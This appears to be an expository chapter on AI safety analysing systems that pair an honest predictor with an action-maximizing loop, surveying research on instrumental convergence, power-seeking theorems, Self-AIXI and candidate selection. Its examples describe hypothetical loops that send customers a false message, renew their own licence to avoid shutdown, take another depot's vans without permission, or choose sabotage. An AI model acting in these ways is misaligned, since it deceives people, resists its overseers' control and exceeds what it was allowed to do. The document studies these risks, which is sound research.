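The general reason takes one line of algebra. Let V(a) again be the expected score of action a, and let σa be the action's mirror image. If the forecasts are invariant, then P(σo | σa) = P(o | a), and

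$$V(\sigma a) - V(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,\bigl[U(\sigma o) - U(o)\bigr]$$

Any difference between an action and its mirror image comes from the score U. If U measured distance from 0, the two pushes would tie at position 0. Because U measures distance from 5 instead, the right push scores better by 1.

The same thing happened at the delivery firm, where switching the score from parcels to miles changed the chosen action but not the forecasts. The loop can select an action for its effects even when every forecast is disinterested.

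This does not contradict the theorem, and it is partly intentional. LawZero wants any agency to be in explicit code that people can audit. A goal written in one line of a program is easier to inspect than one spread through a network's weights, but people can read a scoring rule and still fail to foresee which action will score highest. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues themselves warned that asking the predictor for plans could bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even without a formal reward. For instance, a goal that is hard to reach within the safety rules may lead to plans that exploit loopholes in them.

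### The properties one at a time

| Property | The forecasts | The selected action |
|---|---|---|
| Not chosen for its effects | Holds, if results don't select the predictor | Fails by design |
| Calibration | Holds as far as training achieved it | Its forecast may be too high |
| No memory between queries | Holds | Fails if the loop keeps records |
| Coordinated deception is rare | Depends on C_bad and R_shell | Does not carry over |
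| Harmless output | Holds only in part | Depends on the score and the candidate set |

The condition in the first row concerns how the firm uses its results. If hiring drivers leads to 1,090 parcels, the firm may add that figure to the training data for a later run. But if it trains several predictors and keeps the one whose forecasts led to the most parcels, it is selecting predictors for the consequences of their forecasts, and the forecasts may drift towards whatever gets profitable actions chosen.

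Calibration means that statements given a 70% probability turn out true about 70% of the time, and that outcomes match expected values on average. The exact posterior stays calibrated when the loop selects the action with the highest forecast, provided that its prior is sound, but a trained approximation may not. Suppose that each of the firm's three actions would deliver 1,050 parcels, and that each forecast is equally likely to be 30 too high or 30 too low, independently of the others. Each forecast is right on average. The highest of the three is 1,080 unless all are too low, which happens one time in eight, so it averages 1,072.5, which is 22.5 parcels more than the firm will deliver. The 2026 paper's result on overconfidence is that the share of questions with overconfident answers shrinks as training continues, but a single such answer can still decide the action.

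A forecast can also be accurate about the wrong quantity. Hubinger and colleagues warned that a planner which picks the action predicted to make the most people happy may pick one that makes them look happy on camera. If the firm's predictor forecasts scanner records, the loop may favour a bonus for each scan, because drivers will then scan parcels they haven't delivered. The labels in Bengio's design are meant to let people ask about the parcels themselves, though Bengio and his coauthors accept that they have only partly solved the problem of finding out what a model represents internally.

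The predictor keeps no record of earlier questions, so it gives the same answer to the same query. The composite can still pursue a goal for months. If the firm runs the loop every Monday and describes the current staff and backlog in each query, last week's hiring affects this week's choice, and the score stays in the code throughout. Bengio and colleagues avoid feeding results back like this when they want the system to stay non-agentic. They add that a hidden agent might try to reconstruct its situation from the text of a question, and a query with a long history gives it more information to use.

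Adding the loop after training leaves the predictor unchanged, so it does not make a hidden deceiver more likely, but it does affect which predictors are dangerous. The rarity argument relies on harm requiring many coordinated errors. With the loop, one inflated forecast is enough to cause a bad action, and sometimes no error is needed. For example, if the harmful event is a week without deliveries, the mile-counting loop would cause it with accurate forecasts by leaving every van in the depot. Unless a filter blocked that choice, nearly all the predictors in the lowest-loss bands would count as dangerous, so R_shell would be close to 1 and the bound would rule out almost nothing.

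The loop can also select a lie even when every forecast is honest. Suppose the firm's deliveries are running late and it wants to minimize complaints. The predictor honestly forecasts 120 complaints if the firm sends no message, 90 if it admits the delay, and 40 if it falsely tells customers that their parcels are on the way, so the loop sends the false message.

Bengio and colleagues do not claim that every forecast is harmless. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. An accurate answer of 55% could help that user, so the planned system would withhold it. The firm's forecasts carry little risk of this kind, even when the loop uses them to select a harmful action.

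## What a forecast assumes about the system's later choices

The delivery firm's table gives 1,120 parcels for "hire temporary drivers". This entry doesn't specify how the hiring comes about or what the firm does afterwards. The predictor has to assume something about both, and its assumptions can affect which action the loop chooses.

### Observing an action and setting it

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 400 of them severely ill. Doctors gave a drug to 300 of the severe cases and 100 of the mild ones.

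| Patients | Treated patients who survived | Untreated patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 180 of 300 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild | 95 of 100 (95%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| All | 275 of 400 (69%) | 490 of 600 (82%) |

The drug helps both groups, but treated patients survive less often overall because doctors treat the sickest. If the records left out severity, a predictor trained on them would forecast 69% survival with the drug and 82% without it. Those forecasts are accurate as long as doctors keep choosing whom to treat. A loop that used them to choose treatments would withhold the drug from everyone, and survival would fall to 70%. Treating everyone would raise it to 81%.

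Write s for severity. Observing a treatment changes the estimate of how ill the patient is, whereas setting the treatment does not:

$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,P(o \mid a, s) \qquad P(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(o \mid a, s)$$

The "do" marks an intervention, an action that someone chooses regardless of s. The loop needs the formula on the right. A predictor can calculate its value from records that include severity, provided nothing else influences both treatment and survival. It can also learn that value from a trial that assigned the drug at random. More records like the original ones would not help.

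A model that generates actions one after another and reads its own earlier actions as input can make the same mistake. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes how such a model treats its own actions as evidence about the task. Its remedy is to treat each action as an intervention once the model has generated it, which requires a causal model of the situation. The problem doesn't arise where no hidden factor affects both actions and outcomes, and according to the paper, many practical domains are probably largely free of it. Ortega, in *Universal AI as Imitation*, turns the remedy into a general rule that an agent should update its beliefs only on the world's responses to its actions.

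Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) do not accept that rule. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, they deliberately let an agent treat its own action as evidence. Their main case is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. Each copy scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice will cooperate. They add that current predictive models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and do not easily allow interventions. The dispute is about cases where a choice carries information about something it doesn't cause, so their argument doesn't apply to the hospital's loop. The loop withholds the drug without regard to severity, so its choice is no evidence of how ill a patient is.

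### One action, two possible futures

Even a correct causal forecast has to assume something about later choices. Suppose the delivery firm can either open a second depot this week or pay for overtime, and scores each option by how many extra parcels it delivers. The depot adds 500 this week. Next week it adds only 200 if the dispatcher keeps to the old routes, but 900 if the loop runs again and picks new ones. Overtime adds 600 this week and 400 next week either way.

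| Action this week | This week | Total under old habits | Total if the loop chooses again |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: open a depot | 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Y: pay for overtime | 6 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

If the forecasts assume the system will follow its old habits, the loop picks overtime, by 10 to 7. If they assume it will keep maximizing, the loop picks the depot, by 14 to 10. The loop runs the same code in both cases, comparing one number for each of the two actions available this week, and it doesn't search over next week's routes. The predictor supplies next week's part of the plan, so someone who audits only the loop can't tell how many steps ahead the composite is planning.

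Either assumption can turn out wrong. If the forecasts assume old habits and the loop does run next week, the firm gets 10 when it could have had 14. If they assume that the loop will run and the manager then switches it off, the firm gets 7 when it could have had 10. If the loop runs with probability p, the depot is worth 7 + 7p on average, which is more than 10 when p exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

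To forecast the loop's next choice, the predictor must also forecast the predictions the loop will use to make that choice. This is easy if the loop runs for only two weeks, because one can solve the second week first. If the loop runs indefinitely, there is no last week to start from, and the predictor has to forecast a system that contains the predictor.

### Policy iteration

The firm can get from the first set of totals to the second with a predictor that only ever forecasts results under current behaviour. The firm's policy, π, is its rule for acting in each situation. V^π(s) is the expected total score from situation s under π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a first and following π afterwards. The firm trains the predictor to forecast Q^π, lets the loop choose the action with the highest forecast in every situation, treats those choices as the new policy, and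 retrains the predictor for that policy. Repeating these steps is called policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning.

In the first round, the forecasts based on old habits are 7 for the depot and 10 for overtime, so the new policy starts with overtime. But the policy also covers the case where the firm already has a depot, and there it picks the new routes, worth 9, over the old ones, worth 2. The forecast for the depot after retraining is therefore 14, and the loop opens the depot in the second round.

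The policy improvement theorem guarantees that a round like this never makes the policy worse:

$$\text{if } Q^{\pi}(s, \pi'(s)) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \text{ for every } s, \text{ then } V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \text{ for every } s$$

Argmax satisfies the first part, since the best action is at least as good as whatever π would have done. The proof starts from the fact that taking the new policy's action now and then returning to π is at least as good as following π throughout. The same holds at the next decision, so taking two of the new actions before returning to π is at least as good as taking one, and so on until the new policy makes every choice. If no single change improves the score in any situation, the policy is optimal. With finitely many situations and actions there are finitely many fixed policies, so repeated improvement ends at an optimal one.

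These guarantees hold only under several conditions. The description of each situation has to include everything that affects what follows. The world has to respond by the same rules after the policy changes, which it won't do if competitors adapt. Total scores have to be finite, so either the process ends or later scores count for less. The forecasts also have to be exact. If each can be off by ε, and each week counts γ times as much as the week before, a round can lower the total by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of one parcel per forecast could lower it by up to 20 parcels.

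The hardest condition for the firm to meet is that the forecasts must be right even for actions it never takes. After the first round, it pays for overtime every time. If it retrains only on what happened, it collects no records of what the loop does with a depot, and the forecast for the depot may stay at 7 indefinitely. Occasionally opening a depot at random would supply the missing records.

Each retraining in this process can reward only accuracy, as Bengio and colleagues' consequence-invariant training requires. The composite still moves from 10 to 14 by learning to accept a worse result this week in exchange for a better one next week.

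### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, took this idea to its theoretical limit. They started from AIXI, an idealized agent that weighs all computable hypotheses about its environment and plans by exhaustive search. Their version, Self-AIXI, replaces the search with a prediction of its own behaviour:

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_{a} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

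Here h is the history so far, ξ is a weighted mixture of hypotheses about the environment, and ζ is a weighted mixture of hypotheses about the agent's own policy. The agent forecasts its return from each action, assuming that ζ will choose all later actions, and takes the action with the highest forecast. That action joins the history, and ζ shifts weight towards the policies that predicted it. Since every action comes from an argmax, ζ gradually learns to predict further maximizing. In the firm's case, the forecasts would gradually move from the values in the "old habits" column to those in the other column without separate retraining.

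The main theorem is that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero on the histories Self-AIXI generates. Catt and colleagues also compared small computable approximations of the two agents. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three environments and equally well in two.

The theorem assumes that the policies under consideration include Self-AIXI's own, but the paper doesn't construct such a set. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs one with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult it. The theorem also requires a technical condition, called "sensible off-policy", on actions the agent doesn't take. Catt and colleagues only conjectured that Self-AIXI meets this condition, and according to the 2025 paper, nobody has shown that it holds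 for any combination of policies and environments.

Wyeth (2025) objected in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that this condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". Wyeth's example is an agent that wants to reach another island. It swims well, so its best plan is to jump in and swim. But it isn't certain that once in the water it would choose to swim rather than sink, so it stays ashore and never learns that it would have swum. The firm that never opens a depot has the same problem. Wyeth proposed a replacement theorem in which the agent only has to be nearly sure that it will go on maximizing, but later marked the proof as broken, because forecasts for actions the agent doesn't usually take can still be too low.

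Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repaired the result by having the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. They proved that Self-AIXI then comes within a chosen margin of optimal in the long run without the disputed condition, though its hypotheses must still include its own policy. They proved a similar result for their own agent, AIQI, which doesn't model the environment and forecasts only its own returns. With γ = 0.9 and a margin of a tenth of the reward scale, the AIQI theorem covers agents that act at random in up to one step in a thousand. A single random action could still drown the swimmer. Catt and colleagues had chosen a weaker standard of optimality than Kim and Lee did, noting that agents that meet the strictest standards "die with certainty".

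The loop can still include some planning. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that searches k steps ahead and uses its self-model for everything after that. Once the self-model has learned to predict k-step planning, the same search amounts to planning 2k steps ahead, and the effective planning depth keeps growing. Under further assumptions, the agent converges to planning with no limit on the number of steps. Its forecasts already account for improvements it has yet to make, whereas ordinary policy iteration can use an improvement only after new forecasts are made.

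### Predictors trained on other agents' choices

Many predictors learn from records of people or programs other than the loop. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) analyses two ways in which this goes wrong even if the predictor fits its data perfectly. The agents in the paper sample their actions instead of using argmax. The predictor estimates how often successful agents took each action in the current situation, and the agent draws an action with those frequencies.

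"Auto-suggestive delusion" is the hospital's problem in a sequence of actions. In one example, a trader with private information buys before prices rise and sells before they fall, so every recorded trade makes a profit. A model trained on these records without the private information learns that both buying and selling lead to profit. When it trades by itself, half its trades lose money, but it still forecasts a profit each time.

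In "predictor-policy incoherence", the hidden factor is the policy behind the later actions. Douglas and colleagues use a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first pick wins half the time, and anything else loses. If the training data come from players who pick at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them pick a heart later. A maximizing loop would compare 25% with 50% and always start with a heart. Their sampling agent starts with a heart two times in three. When it starts with a diamond, it always picks two more and wins, so the 25% forecast, which is correct for the random players, is wrong for the agent that uses it.

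Douglas and colleagues propose to fix both faults by retraining the model on its own actions. In the card game, after the first round of conditioning on success, a player who starts with a diamond always wins. Each further round doubles the odds of starting with one, from 1 to 2 in the first round to 256 to 1 by the tenth. They prove that this process converges to an optimal policy when the game is finite, the reward is all or nothing, and the initial policy gives every action some chance. Drawing actions at random helps because it keeps producing games that start with a diamond, whereas a strict argmax loop retrained only on its own games would have no records of such games.

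The experiments partly support the remedy. One model learned from experts who knew the full code of a 15-switch padlock, five switches of which changed from game to game. Retraining cut the measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, but accuracy rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, presumably because the model still had no way to determine the five changing switches. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised the average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when the model moved first. The measure of incoherence fell after one round and then rose above its starting value. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees coherence only in the limit, but it means that better play was not a sign of greater coherence.

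### Keeping later behaviour fixed

A designer can stop the forecasts from relying on the loop's future choices, most directly by specifying the later behaviour in the query, for example "open a depot this week, then keep to the April timetable". If the query leaves this out, a predictor with broad knowledge may infer from the records that software now picks the routes, and base its forecast on what that software is likely to choose.

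The firm can also train the predictor only on records from before it introduced the loop. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI, when it learns from another policy's history, can choose the actions with the highest value under that policy, and so may never approach the optimum. They count this as a limitation, but it is useful to a designer who wants bounded planning, because it allows only one round of policy improvement. Retraining on the loop's results would remove the limit. Including a log of the loop's past choices in each query might also remove it, because Self-AIXI learns to predict its own maximizing from such a log. The firm could also score only the current week, which would leave later choices out of the total.

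Assuming in the forecast that the firm will keep its old habits does not by itself make the loop follow them. If the loop runs every Monday, it will choose next week's routes whatever this week's forecast assumed. If the forecasts always assume old habits, the firm pays for overtime and gets 10, but it would still switch to the new routes if somebody else opened a depot. To make the assumption true, the firm has to run the loop once and then leave later decisions to the dispatcher.

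Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately keep both faults by choosing training data that lead a model to simulate agents with false beliefs about what they control or which long sequences of actions they could complete. They didn't test this, and their results suggest that retraining the model on its own actions would make such beliefs fade. Naming the April timetable in the query also gives up the 400 extra parcels the depot could have brought, but it doesn't depend on a false belief, and the manager can read the assumption and change it.

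## Why maximizing can favour gaining power

Suppose the delivery firm's software needs a weekly licence, and the manager adds two actions to the candidate set, renewing the licence and letting it lapse. If the licence lapses, the dispatcher changes nothing next week, and the firm delivers 1,000 parcels over 9,000 miles. If the firm renews it, the loop runs again next week and can select any of the three original actions. A loop that maximizes parcels delivered will select renewal, because the firm can then hire drivers and deliver 1,120 parcels. A loop that minimizes miles will also select renewal, because the firm can then reroute the vans and drive 8,200 miles. Both scores favour keeping the loop running, even though they favour different actions next week and neither includes a term for the licence.

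This is a small case of instrumental convergence. The general argument that a composite system will favour gaining or keeping options has four premises:

1. The predictor correctly forecasts what the system would bring about with the extra options.
2. The candidate set contains an action that gains or keeps those options.
3. The score counts outcomes late enough for the options to pay off.
4. Nothing else in the score or the system penalizes or blocks the action enough to cancel the benefit.

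Each premise could fail at the firm. The licence would not change the forecast if the predictor assumed that the dispatcher would ignore the software, and it would not change the score if the score covered only this week. The loop would not affect the renewal if the manager renewed licences without consulting it. And if the score subtracted a fee worth 150 parcels, the parcel-counting loop would let the licence lapse, because 1,120 − 150 is only 970. If the score left out the fee, the loop would renew the licence even if it wasn't worth the fee.

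Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that even harmless goals can lead agents to seek power. They suggested narrowing an agent's knowledge, limiting its actions, shortening the period over which it plans, and adding a separate guardrail. Each measure targets one of the four premises, in the same order.

### Four outcomes

The licence case is one-sided because renewing leaves every option open, including changing nothing. More often, an action opens some options and closes others. Suppose "stop" leads to one final outcome and "continue" leads to a choice among three others. Suppose also that the scores of the four outcomes are independent draws from one continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest score, so continuing is best with probability three quarters.

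The same count works for any four different numbers. There are 24 ways to assign scores of 10, 7, 4 and 1 to the outcomes, and in 18 of them the 10 goes to an outcome behind "continue". With k outcomes behind "continue" and one behind "stop", the top score is behind "continue" in k/(k + 1) of the assignments.

The result depends on what the predictor assumes about the later choice:

| Assumption about the choice after "continue" | Forecast score of continuing | Share of scores that favour continuing |
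|---|---|---|
| The loop picks the best outcome | Highest of three | 75% |
| A fixed routine always picks the same outcome | One of the three | 50% |
| Someone picks at random | Average of three | 50%, if scores are uniform between 0 and 1 |

Extra outcomes help only if the system will choose among them by the same score. It also matters what continuing costs. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and continuing costs c, the share that favours continuing is

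$$\frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}$$

A penalty of 0.25, a quarter of the scale, lowers the share to 50.1%. In this example, the tendency therefore persists under small penalties but not large ones.

### Optimal policies

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, extended this kind of counting to Markov decision processes. These are models with a finite number of states, in which each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a score, and an optimal policy collects the highest possible expected total. The paper defines the power of a state s as the ability to do well under many reward functions:

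$$\mathrm{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr]$$

V* is the highest total reward the agent can collect from s under reward function R, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the previous step's. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current state's reward, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the agent stays in its final outcome forever. The state after "stop" then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the state after "continue" has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

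One of the paper's theorems compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the model, each reachable only through its own action. It applies if the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after the other, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the action with more futures as favour the other.

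A related result covers agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future. If such an agent can reach more than one state where it could stay for good, then for any one of those states, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour ending up elsewhere as favour staying there. Researchers often model shutdown as a state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it.

Even in these models, the optimal route can lead to less power. The paper describes one route to a state from which the agent can reach three final outcomes and another to a state from which it can reach only two of them. The first state has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the route to the second state is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, because the other route is a detour.

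A predictor with a maximizing loop only partly meets the conditions. The loop follows an optimal policy if its forecasts are exact and correctly assume that later choices will be optimal, as they do once policy iteration has finished. Forecasts that assume past behaviour will continue can lead to a different policy. The firm's software also can't observe everything that matters, and its possible futures are unlikely to be exact copies of one another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge such gaps and say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

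### Decision-makers that a new score can redirect

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the decision-maker be optimal. They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the score, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In their Pac-Man example, going left leads to death by a ghost, and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. The scores 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and a fruit scores highest in four of them.

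Their theorem about expected scores requires that the chance of choosing an option depend only on the options' expected scores. The larger group of options must also contain n copies of the smaller group, each made by swapping outcomes in a way that leaves the whole menu unchanged. Then at least n times as many rearrangements of the score favour the larger group as the smaller one. With n = 3, this gives the three quarters in the four-outcome case.

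Argmax chooses by expected scores alone, as long as it breaks ties at random. Karnofsky's code instead keeps the first tied action on the list. The theorem applies even if the forecasts are wrong, but then the action the loop picks may not lead to more options in reality.

The requirement about copies is harder to meet. A loop that compares four whole plans, "stop" and three versions of "continue", has three copies. A loop that compares only two actions and assumes a fixed routine afterwards has one copy, which guarantees only an even split. Small irregularities can also leave no copies. Suppose each plan for continuing reaches its intended outcome nine times in ten and otherwise ends in the same outcome as stopping. No swap of outcomes turns "stop" into one of the other plans, so the theorem does not apply. Continuing is still best for three quarters of random scores. If M is the highest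 score among the three intended outcomes and S is the score for stopping, 0.9M + 0.1S is greater than S exactly when M is greater than S. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient for the tendency but not necessary.

Turner and Tadepalli prove the same bound for programs that minimize the score or accept any option above a threshold. Even a program that picks one of the four plans at random will continue three times in four, so the count alone does not show that maximizing is special. But if someone adds 96 worthless actions to the options, the random program continues only 3% of the time, while the maximizing loop never picks them and still continues for three quarters of scores.

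The tendency to gain power also depends on the predictor's ability. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game, far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a perfect maximizer of a random score over final screens will usually leave. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never learned how to leave, and no change to the score could make it do so. A loop whose predictor could not forecast anything beyond the first room would have the same limitation. Better forecasts can therefore strengthen the tendency, even if they are entirely honest.

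Whether the score depends on outcomes or directly on actions also matters. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves. If each move gets its own random score, climbing down the ladder is best only one time in five, even in a version of the game where every other move is fatal. Turner and Tadepalli consider this kind of retargetability less worrying, but also less useful.

Turner has since written on his website, turntrout, that the focus on optimal policies is misleading for AI alignment work. He recommends the 2022 paper instead for explaining power-seeking to machine-learning researchers.

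### Scores that people write on purpose

Designers choose scores for a purpose, not at random. The firm's score counts parcels because parcels bring in money, and most rearrangements of it would be absurd. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we learn little about a given agent by rearranging its scores, because it maximizes only the score it has. If stopping scores 10 and the other outcomes score 7, 4 and 1, the loop stops, even though it would continue under 18 of the 24 rearrangements.

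Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The licence case gives this some support. Renewing the licence leaves open every outcome that a lapse would bring about, so no score based only on next week's parcels and miles can favour a lapse. Because this holds for every such score, the argument here needs no assumptions about how scores are distributed. It does need them when gaining some options means losing others, as it usually does.

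Thorstad also questions how the theorems count outcomes. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. If outcomes are counted as the theorems count them, most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland, and designers could make agents safe by building a big enough one. If an agent would instead treat all those states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

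The four-outcome case has the same weakness. Suppose the system can choose one of ten colours for its status light as it shuts down. If all 13 outcomes are scored independently, stopping is best for 10/13 of the possible scores, or 77%. If the scores ignore the light, the ten colours count as one outcome, and continuing is again best for three quarters of them. In a composite, one can read the score to see which differences count, but a theorem about all possible scores doesn't specify a score to check.

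### Gallow's biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent has random desires. He distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. For example, being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more and might fail. He proves that in a one-off decision between any two actions, random desires are just as likely to favour one as the other.

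This is consistent with the three quarters in the four-outcome case. Stopping is as likely as not to beat any single plan for continuing, such as "continue, then take the second outcome". Continuing is favoured because the loop takes the best of three such plans. Gallow recognizes this bias towards actions that allow more choices later. He also finds biases towards keeping one's desires unchanged and towards actions that leave less to chance.

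The bias against chance can work against gaining power. An action's expected score is a weighted average of the scores of its possible outcomes. If those scores are independent and have variance σ², the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2 \sum_o P(o \mid a)^2$$

When an action could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes, its expected score has a quarter of the variance it would have with one certain outcome, so it is rarely very high or very low. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an action with a more certain outcome is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. Gallow points out that an agent that improves its own abilities might leave more to chance, because it wouldn't know what it would choose afterwards. The bias can also be modest. In his illustration, three actions that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29% of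 being chosen. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligence.

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that such arguments also need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts do not support the dangerous conclusions. Because the loop ranks actions by expected score, it already has a definition of promotion, but one still has to show that gaining power raises that score.

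### How far power can be ranked

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state what is right about the idea without assuming a reward for every state. His agents move through a finite decision tree and maximize an expected score over final outcomes. He assumes that the random scores favour no outcome in advance, rule out no pattern of scores, and almost never rate all outcomes equally. A position's power depends on the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about from it. He compares four definitions:

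| What the stronger position makes possible | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| Everything the weaker one does, and more | Is more likely to choose the stronger position |
| More than the weaker one in every direction | Is practically certain to choose it |
| A relabelled copy of what the weaker one does, and more | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| More than a relabelled copy in every direction | Is more likely to choose it |

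"In every direction" means that, from the stronger position, the agent could take whatever it could achieve from the weaker one and shift a little more probability from any outcome to any other. Extra money or computing power might come close to this.

Gallow objects that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then its usefulness is trivial, since free birthday candles are useful in the same sense. Tarsney replies that his results are simple but imply that an agent able to reach a position stronger in every direction would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

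His main negative result is that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. Position B lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. If three outcomes score 1 and one scores 0, the agent's best expected score is 1 in A and 5/6 in B. If only one outcome scores 1, it is 1/3 in A and 1/2 in B. An agent satisfied by three of the outcomes therefore prefers A, while an agent satisfied by only one prefers B, so no ranking of the two positions by power predicts both choices.

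Tarsney concludes that there is at least "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may be of limited use for prediction. It is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. It would be less useful in a world of many competing powers, where seeking more power is risky and closes off other options. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals. He also leaves open when one agent's gain in power takes power from others. Gains in power don't always do so. For example, if four friends order a pizza and each would go along with any topping that another suggested, each has complete power over the pizza.

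### What the argument implies for a composite

None of these results requires the predictor to have desires. When the loop compares four whole plans, as at the delivery firm, a new score changes the loop's choice but not the forecasts. If the predictor has to forecast the loop's later choice, that forecast does depend on the score, but the predictor only needs information about the loop's goal and doesn't have to have that goal itself. In the licence case, the loop renews because the forecast number is higher with renewal, and the predictor gains nothing from it.

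The theorems describe how a selection rule behaves across many possible scores, but a deployed system has particular scores, forecasts and actions. Anyone who knows those details can compare 1,120 with 1,000 without the statistics. The tendency is more informative about a general-purpose composite whose users will supply scores nobody has seen yet, though their requests won't be random either.

Thorstad separates three claims that are often conflated: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the theorems do not establish the last claim. He writes that money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

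That comparison is less reassuring for a loop with a narrow score, because a person who leaves the bank alone is weighing the money against other values, while the parcel-counting loop scores options only by parcels. The firm's candidate set doesn't include sabotaging a rival's vans, but if it did, and the predictor forecast 1,121 parcels from sabotage, one more than from hiring drivers, the loop would choose sabotage.

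## How many actions are considered and where they come from

The delivery firm's loop never sabotaged a rival because sabotage wasn't on its list of actions. Suppose the list now includes a fourth action, taking another depot's vans without permission, and the predictor accurately forecasts 1,300 parcels for it.

| Action | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1,000 |
| Reroute the vans | 1,040 |
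| Hire temporary drivers | 1,120 |
| Take another depot's vans without permission | 1,300 |

The parcel-counting loop now takes the vans because its list of actions has changed. The predictor, the score, the code and the forecasts for the first three actions are the same as before.

A small search does not keep a system tool-like under Karnofsky's test, because a loop over three actions selects by forecast outcomes in the same way as a loop over three million. It can, however, keep the system from choosing very unusual actions, though how well it does so depends on where the candidates come from.

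### Four sources of candidates

| Source | Number of candidates | What keeps a harmful action out |
|---|---|---|
| A short list written by people | A handful | The people's judgment |
| Samples from a model of ordinary human proposals | As many as the program draws | Rarity |
| Open-ended search by a program | As many as computing time allows | Only the score and the forecasts |
| Sequences built step by step | k options over T steps give k^T plans | Judgment about single steps, which may not cover the whole plan |

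A dispatcher who writes down three options has usually ruled out the terrible ones without noticing. The list therefore reflects some of the values that the score omits, but it also lacks any good option the dispatcher didn't think of.

A model trained on past dispatchers' suggestions can supply more candidates. The base distribution gives the probability that the model proposes each action. Most of its proposals are ordinary, and a few are strange.

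An open-ended search tries any instruction that the firm's software can express, including ones no person would propose. It will find van theft or ways of gaining power if these raise the score.

When the loop builds a plan step by step, even a short list of options can produce a very large number of plans. Four options a week over 12 weeks give 4¹², or 16,777,216, plans. A manager can vet all four options without looking at more than a few of the plans. The loop may not list the plans either, if its forecasts already assume that it will keep maximizing in later weeks.

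### The chance of reaching a rare action

Suppose the firm samples candidates independently from the model of ordinary proposals, and that a harmful action with the highest score of all has a probability p of one in a million per sample. The loop selects it whenever it appears, so the chance of harm with n samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

| Samples | Chance that the harmful action appears and wins |
|---|---|
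| 10 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The same predictor, score and generator are almost certainly harmless with 10 samples and almost certainly harmful with 10 million. Testing at the smaller size would give little warning, because a thousand trial runs with 10 samples each total 10,000 samples and have only a 1% chance of revealing the problem. A larger candidate set also gives the loop more chances to find an action whose forecast is too high.

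### Best-of-n selection

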